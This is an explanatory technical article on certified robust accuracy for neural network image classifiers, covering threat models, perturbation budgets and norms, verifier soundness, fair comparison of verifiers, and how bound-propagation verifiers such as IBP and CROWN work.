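# Certified robust accuracy: measuring provable robustness of neural networks and comparing verification methods fairly

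## What certified robust accuracy measures

Certified robust accuracy measures how well a neural network classifier withstands small, deliberate changes to its inputs. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a program, the verifier, has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Researchers report it mostly for image classifiers, next to clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Many papers call it "certified accuracy" or "verified accuracy" for short, and some call clean accuracy "natural" or "standard" accuracy.

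The measure exists because of adversarial examples. An image classifier uses pixel values to compute a score for each class, then picks the class with the highest score. An attacker can calculate pixel changes that make a wrong class score highest but are too faint for a person to notice. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, mention a self-driving car that misreads road signs and a spam filter that might let a message through once the sender deletes a single common word.

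### The local robustness question

A robustness guarantee covers only a set of changes defined in advance. The usual choice is a ball around the original image x, meaning all images x′ in which no pixel value differs from its value in x by more than a perturbation budget ε.

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}$$

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values from 0 to 255. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every value move up or down by up to eight steps. Even if values move only in whole steps, each has up to 17 possible settings, so the ball can hold 17 to the power of 3,072 images, which is too many to test one by one.

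The margin tells us how close the network is to a mistake on any one of them. Write f(x′) for the vector of scores and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x') = f(x')_y - \max_{j \neq y} f(x')_j$$

The network classifies x′ correctly when the margin m(x′) is positive. It is robust at x when the smallest margin in the ball, $m^*(x) = \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} m(x')$, is positive. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that deciding whether the network is robust at x only requires the sign of that minimum.

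A linear classifier with two classes shows how tiny pixel changes can flip a prediction. Its margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The worst permitted change shifts each value by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so the margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the drop is about 0.96, more than enough to erase a clean margin of 0.7. This calculation is exact for a linear classifier, but it doesn't work for a neural network, because the network's units switch on and off as the image moves through the ball, which changes the effective weights.

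### Why attacks were not enough

An attack searches the ball around x for an image that the network misclassifies. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, moves the image a small step that way, pulls it back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the attack finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust at x. If it finds none, the minimum margin may be positive, or the attack may have missed such an image. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack, so it depends on how good the attack is.

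Researchers overrated their own defences this way for years. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means the network gave the attack no useful direction to follow even though adversarial examples existed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes ten detection methods that adapted attacks broke before that study and thirteen more defences that were broken after it. Adversarial training, which trains the network on examples produced by attacks, has held up better than the other defences, but it doesn't prove robustness either.

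A more recent case suggests how large the error can be. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the published code and ran AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, at ε = 8/255. The defence still classified 61.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then tested the attack by retraining the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial neighbour. The original evaluation found that neighbour only 60% of the time.

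Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack from known techniques. A 500-step PGD run lowered the measured robust accuracy to 54.0%. They next computed the perturbations on a copy of the network that used a plain average in place of CrossMax and applied them to the real defence, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning lowered it to 11.3%. The sample was only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but measured accuracy fell from 61.8% to 11.3% with no change to the defence.

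### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier comes at the minimum margin from below. It computes a number L that provably lies at or under m*(x), for the whole ball at once. If L is positive, the network is robust at x against every attack that stays in the ball, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) spells out, and that includes attacks nobody has invented yet. An attack supplies a limit from above: the smallest margin it found, U, can never be lower than the true minimum. So L ≤ m*(x) ≤ U, and each instance ends in one of three ways:

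- proved, if L is positive;
- refuted, if U is zero or negative, in which case there is a concrete counterexample to inspect;
- undecided, if L is zero or negative and U is still positive.

An instance may be undecided only because the bound is loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives the bounds for one image of a handwritten 8. A looser method could guarantee only that the score for 8 minus the score for 2 stayed above −0.0355, while a tighter method raised that guarantee to 0.1793. The looser method had already ruled out the other eight digits, so the tighter bound on this comparison completed the proof.

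Two properties of verifiers matter for everything that follows. A verifier is sound if it never calls an input proved when the ball contains an adversarial example:

$$V(f, x, y, \varepsilon) = \text{proved} \;\Rightarrow\; m^*(x) > 0$$

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance by proof or counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return only a negative lower bound L, which leaves the instance undecided. Certification requires soundness. Completeness is useful but not required, and it can take a lot of computation. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that complete verification is NP-complete, and that all the complete methods they describe take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, complete verifiers therefore run with a time limit, which Kaulen and colleagues set at 1,000 seconds per instance. An instance still unsettled at the limit stays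 undecided, as it can with an incomplete verifier.

Some papers use the same label for refuted and undecided cases. Li and colleagues, for instance, define a verifier as a procedure that returns true or false. "False" from an incomplete verifier can mean that the network fails on some image in the ball or that the bound was too loose to prove robustness, so a network may be robust even where it is not verified.

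### The formula and the order of the four accuracies

For a test set of N inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the certified robust accuracy of a network f under a verifier V at budget ε is

$$\mathrm{CRA}(f, V, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[V(f, x_i, y_i, \varepsilon) = \text{proved}\big]$$

where the indicator **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The formula needs no separate check that the network classifies the clean image correctly. The ball contains the clean image, so a proof for the correct label covers it too. A network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball is perfectly stable there and earns nothing. N counts every test input, including those the network gets wrong from the start.

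True robust accuracy is the share of inputs with m*(x) > 0, whether or not anyone can prove it. It is usually what people want to know, and usually nobody can compute it. But it has a fixed place among the other figures:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true robust} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy because a sound verifier certifies only robust inputs. True robust accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy because a robust input survives every attack within the budget. Empirical robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because an input counts towards it only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly.

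If the verifier is unsound, the inequality between certified and true robust accuracy is no longer guaranteed, though the other two still hold because they do not involve the verifier. The certified figure may then lie anywhere, even above the empirical one. If it is above the empirical one, there must be a mistake somewhere, because at least one input has both a claimed proof of robustness and a claimed counterexample.

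The mistake can also be in the attack rather than the verifier. An early version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed, so the robust accuracy it reported was not a valid upper bound. They now save the adversarial images to disk and use a separate script to check them against the original defence. Comparing accuracy with and without an attack can expose errors as well. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed that the paper on the SABRE defence reported 83.57% accuracy on a speech dataset without an attack and 95.68% under one. An attack that is allowed to leave the input unchanged cannot raise accuracy. After he corrected one line of the evaluation code, SABRE's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

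Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images. The verifier proves 60 of these robust, an attack finds adversarial examples for 20, and 10 remain undecided when time runs out. Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy is 60%. True robust accuracy on these images lies between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the undecided ten are robust. The width of that interval is the undecided share of the test set. If a longer run proves seven of the ten robust and refutes the other three, certified accuracy rises to 67% and empirical robust accuracy falls to 67%, which establishes that true robust accuracy was 67% all along.

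Real intervals can be much wider. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports results for several networks, each tested on 500 images with a PGD attack and two incomplete verifiers. One verifier replaces the network's nonlinear steps with a linear programme (LP). The other, SDP-FO, uses a semidefinite programme, which can account for how the network's units vary together. The table shows three of the networks. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. Newer verifiers have replaced both, but the same reasoning applies to their results.

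| Network | Data and ε | Clean | After PGD | Proved by SDP-FO | Proved by LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-LP | MNIST, 0.1 | 92.8% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

For MLP-LP, attack and proof together pin the true figure to within one percentage point. For CNN-B-Adv they leave 31 points open. (A warning about vocabulary: Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share that a verifier proves, which is the opposite end of the interval from the usual meaning.)

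### One number for a network and a verifier

Certified robust accuracy depends on both the network f and the verifier V, so it measures the two together. People use it to compare the robustness of networks and to compare how much verifiers prove.

Using the same verifier for both networks is not enough to make a comparison fair, as the table shows. With the LP verifier, certified accuracy is 79.4% for MLP-LP and 0.4% for CNN-A-Adv. With SDP-FO, it is 80.2% for MLP-LP and 87.8% for CNN-A-Adv. CNN-A-Adv is the more robust network on this test, so the LP ranking is wrong. At least 87.8% of the images are robust for CNN-A-Adv, while at most 81.2% can be for MLP-LP, because the network misclassified the rest or the attack broke them. In general, if one network's certified accuracy is higher than another's empirical robust accuracy on the same inputs and at the same budget, the first is more robust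 on those inputs, whichever sound verifier supplied the proofs.

Often the intervals for two networks overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, ran three verifiers on the same 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. An LP verifier certified 3% of the images for a network called Grad-NN and 78% for one called LP-NN. A verifier based on the size of the network's gradient certified 65% for Grad-NN and 7% for LP-NN. Each network did better under the verifier whose bound its developers had trained it to make tight, a practice known as certified training. A semidefinite verifier that wasn't used to train either network certified 80% for both. Under the PGD attack, Grad-NN still classified 85% of the images correctly and LP-NN 82%, so the true robust accuracy is between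 80% and 85% for Grad-NN and between 80% and 82% for LP-NN.

Certified robust accuracy can differ between papers even when the named network and verification method are the same. For Grad-NN at the same budget, Raghunathan and colleagues report 3% with an LP verifier and 80% with a semidefinite one, while Maleki and Adibi report 42% and 88%. Different test images or a different implementation could explain the gap.

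A fair comparison of verifiers keeps the network, inputs, perturbation budget and computing time fixed, and counts the proofs each verifier produces. Among sound verifiers, the one with the higher count is the better prover on that network. The difference does not reflect the network's true robust accuracy, which is the same whichever verifier is used. Someone who cares only about the network can combine verifiers, since one sound proof per input is enough. Maleki and Adibi's method runs a fast verifier first and passes only the unproved inputs to a slower, tighter one, so the combined certified accuracy is at least that of the best single verifier. In one of their MNIST experiments, certified accuracy rose from 22% with the tighter verifier alone to 36% with both, because the tighter one had failed to converge on some inputs.

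When a paper introduces a new network and a new verifier together, a rise in certified accuracy could come from either. One can find out which by running the old verifier on the new network and the new verifier on the old network.

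## Choosing the threat model and the perturbation budget

Swapping networks and verifiers in this way is informative only if every run covers the same set of altered images, which the threat model defines. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights and succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, so only the shape and size of the set of images matter.

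### The usual balls and budgets

Write δ = x′ − x for the change to an image. Three norms are in common use for measuring its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The previous section used the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker can alter a few values a lot or many values slightly. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so altering twice as many values halves the average change allowed.

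Most papers use one of a few budgets. With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], the usual ℓ∞ budgets are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, attack-based tests commonly use an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Most certified results on ImageNet use ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and upwards and come from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image.

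These values are conventions. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used 0.3 and 8/255 in their 2017 work on adversarial training, and later papers kept both so that results would be comparable. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, trained their own networks at the same two values. The smaller budgets, 0.1 and 2/255, spread with certified training, whose early methods could prove little at the larger ones. Some verification papers go lower still. Bosman and colleagues mention 0.012 as a widely used budget for MNIST, which is 25 times smaller than 0.3, so a certified accuracy "on MNIST" means almost nothing until the budget is known. (Whether any of these budgets matches a real hazard is a separate matter.)

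### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm always implies a certificate in another, but usually a much weaker one. Suppose a verifier has proved an image robust to every change of ℓ2 length at most r. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can move all d pixel values by ε at once, which gives a change of length

$$\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers a change of ε in every input value only if ε is at most r/√d, where d is the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 implies an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Reaching 8/255 this way would require an ℓ2 certificate of 1.74. The implied ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger. ImageNet classifiers commonly take 224 × 224 colour images with 150,528 values, for which an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 implies an ℓ∞ certificate of only 0.33/255, about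 a third of one brightness step.

An ℓ∞ certificate also gives only a weak ℓ2 guarantee. For example, a proof at 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255 to a single colour value, even though the ℓ2 norm of that change is only 0.035. The table gives the strongest guarantee that each certificate implies for every network on CIFAR-10.

| Certificate | Implied ℓ∞ budget | Implied ℓ2 budget | Implied ℓ1 budget |
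|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 at 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 at 0.5 | 0.04/255 | 0.009 | 0.5 |

A certified accuracy of 60% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The bound is probably loose, because the network may be robust to ℓ∞ changes that the ℓ2 proof doesn't cover. The ℓ2 result gives no lower bound at 8/255.

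The choice of norm largely determines which verifiers people can use. In the survey by Li and colleagues, bound propagation and the other linear relaxations work best for ℓ∞ and give looser results for ℓ2 and ℓ1. Randomized smoothing was the only approach that scaled to ImageNet, and it worked well for ℓ2 and ℓ1 but gave no useful ℓ∞ guarantee at that size.

### Pixel units

A budget can also be wrong by a constant factor without any error message. Most image classifiers don't receive raw pixel values. The code first subtracts the mean μ of the data set and divides by its standard deviation σ:

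$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

When inputs are normalized as z = (x − μ)/σ, a change of ε in x becomes a change of ε/σ in z. On CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.25 for each colour channel, so a true budget of 2/255 corresponds to about 8/255 in normalized units. Someone who sets the budget to 2/255 after normalization has verified robustness only for a true budget of about 0.5/255.

If a unit error makes the perturbation budget a quarter of the stated one, the proofs are still valid, but only for the smaller ball. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 30.49% at 2/255 and 4.98% at 8/255. With this error, that network's certified accuracy at 8/255 would be reported as about 30% instead of 5%.

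The simplest way to ensure that the verifier's budget applies to raw pixels is to make normalization the first layer of the network. One can also undo the normalization on the lower and upper limits that the verifier received for each input, then check that they lie the right number of brightness steps from the original image. Many verifiers also clip the perturbation ball to the valid pixel range, which is harmless because no real image lies outside that range.

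### Rankings that depend on the budget

Even with the norm and units settled, a single budget can give a misleading comparison. Every image that a network classifies correctly has a critical radius, the largest budget at which the network is robust there. Take five images and two networks, with radii in units of 1/255:

| | Critical radii | Robust at ε = 2 | Robust at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1, 6, 6, 6 | 60% | 60% |
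| Network B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 0% |

A paper that tests at 2/255 will correctly report that B is far better, while one that tests at 5/255 will correctly report that A is. Some papers average the radii, which puts A ahead by 4 to 3 but hides the two images that A loses to very small changes.

Plotting certified accuracy against the budget ε avoids comparing networks at a single budget. At each ε, the curve shows the share of all test images that the verifier has proved robust at that budget or a larger one. It starts at or below clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. If one network's curve lies above another's throughout, the choice of budget doesn't affect their ranking, and if the curves cross, the plot shows the budget at which the ranking changes.

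*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which a benchmark may use different values of ε for different images. The percentage of instances proved in such a benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers, but it is not a certified accuracy at any single value of ε.

### Measuring the critical radius

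Bosman and colleagues measured such curves for twelve fully connected MNIST networks that are common in the verification literature, none of them adversarially trained. They took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those that each network classified correctly, which left 2,301 image-network pairs. For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 budgets between 0.001 and 0.399 with a complete branch-and-bound verifier, allowing one hour per query.

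A proof of robustness at one budget also holds at every smaller budget, and a counterexample at one budget also rules out robustness at every larger one, so the search doesn't need all 200 queries. Bosman and colleagues ran two queries at a time and stopped one early when the other's result made it redundant. On the training images, this took about 12 queries and nearly two hours of elapsed time per image. Time-outs or memory failures left a gap wider than one grid step for only 61 of the 2,301 pairs.

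The ranking of two networks reversed on the training images as ε increased. At ε = 0.012, the network "net" was robust on 100% of the images and "relu_4_1024" on 93%, but at ε = 0.04 the figures were 49% and 66%. The two networks also had trouble with different images. The rank correlation between their critical radii was only 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images, compared with averages of 0.55 and 0.39 across all pairs of networks.

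These percentages exclude images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, so they aren't certified accuracies in the sense used here. Multiplying each percentage by the network's clean accuracy on the same images gives its certified accuracy. The correction can be large, since the least accurate of the twelve networks classifies only 75.7% of the MNIST test set correctly.

For eleven of the twelve networks, a statistical test found no conflict with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. It also found no significant difference between training and test images. If the pattern held generally, one could estimate the whole curve from a modest sample. But a test on about 100 images can miss real departures, and the pattern didn't fit most of the adversarially trained networks in the study, which are the ones people most often want a certified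 figure for.

The method also became much less precise on harder data. For a PGD-trained fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 61.7% of the test images had no successful query at any budget. For one PGD-trained convolutional traffic-sign network, every test image ran into time-outs or memory failures between the largest proved budget and the smallest refuted one. The gap between those budgets averaged 0.048, or about 12/255, which is wider than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Queries near the critical radius are the hardest to settle, so more time helps least where the curve is most uncertain. For such networks it is better to plot one curve from the proofs and another from the counterexamples, and to treat the space between them as unknown.

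Few people have the compute to run a dozen one-hour queries per image. Verifying at three or four budgets already shows many crossings, and it takes less compute than three or four full runs if one starts with the largest budget, because a proof at that budget also holds at the smaller ones.

### Training budget and test budget

A network's training budget, the size of the perturbations used in training, is chosen separately from its testing budget. Jia and Rinard varied both. They used binarized networks, whose internal units output only 0 or 1, and verified them with a solver for logical formulas. The solver settled every CIFAR-10 instance within the time limit, so the certified figures are exact and looseness in the verifier can't explain any of the differences below.

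| CIFAR-10 network | Training budget | Clean | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 5/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 46.58% | 26.13% | 8.26% | 2.39% |
| Large | 2/255 | 47.35% | 30.49% | 13.30% | 4.98% |
| Small | 8/255 | 37.75% | 32.18% | 24.82% | 18.93% |
| Large | 8/255 | 35.00% | 31.20% | 26.39% | 22.55% |

The small network did better at a test budget of 2/255 when trained at 8/255 (32.18%) than when trained at 2/255 (26.13%), although its clean accuracy was almost nine points lower. A comparison of two methods at 2/255 should state both the training and test budgets, because readers may otherwise credit a method with a gain that came from a larger training budget.

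The two networks trained at 8/255 also change rank within the table. The small one leads by less than one point at 2/255, while the large one leads at 5/255 and 8/255. Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, so another run might remove the small network's lead. Besides being larger, the large networks had an extra term in their training objective and, for some of their training, used adversarial examples supplied by the verifier.

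For the large network, selecting the training budget by accuracy under PGD would have led to a different choice than selecting it by exact robust accuracy. At a test budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 38.22% after training at 2/255 and 32.45% after training at 8/255. The exact figures were 30.49% and 31.20%, so the apparent advantage of almost six points for training at 2/255 came from counterexamples that PGD missed.

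The budget also shaped the design of these networks. They first round each pixel value to a coarse grid, and Jia and Rinard made the grid step slightly larger than twice the largest budget they planned to test. Each pixel can then round to at most two grid levels within the ball. On MNIST the step is 0.61, so a black background pixel still rounds to 0 after an attacker raises it by 0.3. This helps explain how a network can be robust to a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, where much of each image is pure black, when 8/255 is so hard on CIFAR-10.

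### The limit set by overlapping classes

If the budget is too large, no classifier can reach high certified accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The network must give that grey image one label, so it can be robust only on images of that class, which caps certified accuracy at 10% on a balanced set of ten classes. More generally, a network can't be robust on two images with different labels if their perturbation balls overlap, because it can't give a shared point both labels.

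Zhang and Sun tried to calculate how much certified accuracy this conflict rules out at ordinary budgets. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_k p(y = k \mid x)\big]$$

The Bayes error is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. Spreading the probability of each image evenly over the ball around it represents the requirement that all its neighbours share its label. This blurs the classes into one another and provably never lowers the Bayes error. On a synthetic two-class set called Chan, the Bayes error rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. The final limit counts as failures both points too close to the boundary between the blurred classes and points elsewhere whose most likely label is wrong.

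For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the calculated limit is 67.49%. Zhang and Sun compare it with the best published certified accuracy, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the limit were right, better training methods or verifiers could add fewer than five percentage points to the 2023 result. It could also explain the slow progress at larger budgets, because the limit falls as ε grows.

The figure rests on an estimate of how images are distributed in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps up. Wide bumps make classes overlap even if the images don't, and in so many dimensions the data are far too sparse to show how wide the bumps should be. The choice of width matters because the original Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and the clothing image set FashionMNIST was only 3.1% to 5.2%. Most of the 32.5 points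 lost to the limit on CIFAR-10 come from the later steps.

Critics can also point out that images of different classes in the standard datasets lie well apart. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression destroy information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on over a third of them. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but certified accuracy is measured against the single label each image has in the test set. If no two test images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest test image is robust on all of them. Such a classifier would be useless on new images, but it shows that the limit can apply only to the wider population of images, which nobody can observe directly.

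The formula also seems to be wrong, because it counts the perturbation twice. If one class is at the point 0 on a line and the other is at 2.5ε, a threshold halfway between them classifies both ε-balls correctly, so robust accuracy can be 100%. The formula spreads each class over its ball, then excludes the points within ε of the other class's ball. This removes a quarter of each class and gives a limit of 75%.

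Attack results also suggest that the 67.49% limit is too low. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of tested defences, the best networks still classify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the budget in question. This doesn't refute the limit, because an attack can miss counterexamples. A sound certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% on the full test set would be much stronger evidence against it. Overlap between classes sets some ceiling, but the calculation doesn't establish where it is.

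### Threat models without a norm

Many changes that matter in practice don't fit in a small norm ball. If a camera tilts by two degrees, a pixel on the edge of a dark object may jump from nearly black to nearly white, far outside an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255. The person looking at the picture hardly notices. A more natural threat model describes the change by its own parameters θ and takes in every image that they can produce:

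$$S(x) = \{T_\theta(x) : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

For rotation, T turns the image and θ is the angle, perhaps between −10 and 10 degrees. To verify this with an ordinary tool, one can cut the range into small intervals, compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within each interval, and verify the resulting boxes. Proofs for all the boxes together cover every angle. If the boxes are too loose, narrower intervals tighten them but require more queries. Alternatively, one can put the rotation in front of the network as extra layers, so that the verifier's only input is the angle.

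Camera motion needs up to six parameters, three for position and three for orientation. It also needs a model of the scene, because a moving camera uncovers surfaces that the original photograph doesn't contain. The guarantee holds only as far as the scene model is accurate.

Changes such as weather or handwriting style have no simple formula, but researchers can represent them with a generative model, a network g that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. The threat model is then the set of images g(z) with z close to a starting point. The budget is the maximum distance between z and that point, and its meaning depends on the generator. Two papers that both report results at a distance of 0.1 may therefore cover quite different changes, and neither paper's results apply to kinds of weather that its generator cannot produce.

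Text needs a different kind of budget because words don't change by small amounts. In the spam example from Zhang and Sun, the budget counts edits, so deleting one word is a change of size 1. A threat model can also list the permitted substitutes for each word. With four substitutes at each of 20 positions, there are five options per position, counting the original word, and 5 to the power of 20 possible sentences, about 95 trillion. Some verifiers instead use a ball around the list of numbers that represents a word or sentence in the network. This makes the calculation easier, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any sentence, and a harmless paraphrase may lie outside it.

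Scores under these threat models cannot be compared with ℓ∞ scores, and no factor like √d converts one into the other. The rotations of an image form a curve in pixel space that soon leaves a small ℓ∞ ball around the image and misses most of the points inside it. A network with 90% certified accuracy for rotations up to 10 degrees may therefore have 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and one that does well at that radius may fail when the image is rotated by three degrees.

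## Running the verifier and counting the outcomes

Once the threat model is fixed, the verifier receives a set of images and must find a lower bound L on the smallest margin in that set. Most networks that people verify alternate affine steps, which multiply the previous layer's values by weights and add constants, with ReLU steps, which apply ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each unit. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Affine steps are easy to bound, so verifiers differ mainly in how they treat ReLU.

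A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show the differences. Its margin is

$$\mu(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.1$$

For x below −1, both units output zero and the margin is 0.1. It then rises to 1.1 at x = 0 and stays there. The test input is x = 0, so the ball is the interval from −ε to ε. The margin never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust at every budget, but several of the methods below can't prove it.

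### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. If l and u are the limits before an affine step with weights W and constants b, the limits after it are

$$\hat{l} = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b \qquad \hat{u} = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero, and W⁻ does the same for the negative ones. ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero.

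At ε = 1, x + 1 lies between 0 and 2 and x lies between −1 and 1. After ReLU, the two units lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the lower bound on the margin is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. At ε = 2, the bound is 0 − 2 + 0.1 = −1.9. Both bounds are far below the true minimum of 0.1 because IBP combines values that can't occur together. At ε = 1, it combines ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which requires x = −1, with ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1.

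IBP takes very little compute. Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer, about the work of classifying a few images. It even runs on ImageNet networks, though its bounds there are too loose to prove anything.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN keeps track of how each unit depends on the input by enclosing the unit between two straight lines. If a unit's input z has the same sign throughout the ball, the unit is stable, and ReLU is exactly 0 or exactly z. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the unit is unstable, and CROWN uses

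$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A common rule sets the slope λ to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. To bound the margin from below, CROWN uses the lower line for units with a positive weight and the upper line for units with a negative weight. This gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the ball is as easy to compute as that of a linear classifier.

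At ε = 1, x + 1 is never negative, so that unit is stable and equals x + 1. The other unit, ReLU(x), is at most (x + 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least

$$(x + 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1) + 0.1 = 0.5x + 0.6$$

which is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.1. CROWN finds the exact minimum and proves the input robust.

At ε = 2, both units are unstable. The lower line for ReLU(x + 1) is x + 1, and the upper line for ReLU(x) is 0.5x + 1, so the margin is at least 0.5x + 0.1. This bound is −0.9 at x = −2. It is loose partly because the lower line falls to −1 there, while ReLU can't go below zero.

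α-CROWN treats λ as adjustable and uses gradient steps to find slopes that raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound even if the search stops early. In the example, the lower bound on the margin becomes (λ − 0.5)x + λ − 0.9. With λ = 0.5 the input drops out and leaves −0.4, which is the best that any slope can do. It's an improvement on −0.9 but still not a proof.

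CROWN is more precise than IBP but needs more computation because it multiplies matrices by matrices. According to Li and colleagues, the amount of computation is on the order of the number of layers times the cube of their width, so doubling the width multiplies it by about eight. α-CROWN repeats much of this computation at every gradient step.

Another option is to keep both lower bounds, 0 and z, for each unstable unit and solve the whole problem with a linear programming solver. This again gives −0.4 at ε = 2. Methods that bound each unit separately by linear inequalities cannot give a tighter bound than the full linear programme, a limit Li and colleagues call the "convex barrier". On a typical CIFAR-10 network, solving the full programme took hours or days per image, and the largest perturbation budget it could certify was usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than with a complete verifier.

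Relaxing several units together gets past the barrier. The tightest joint relaxation of the two units in the example gives exactly 0.1. But such a relaxation can require exponentially many constraints, so practical versions relax up to about five units at a time or keep only the most useful constraints.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer programme describes ReLU exactly by giving each unstable unit a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If ẑ is the unit's input, z its output and M the larger of |l| and |u|, the constraints are

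$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge \hat{z}, \quad z \le M a, \quad z \le \hat{z} + M(1-a)$$

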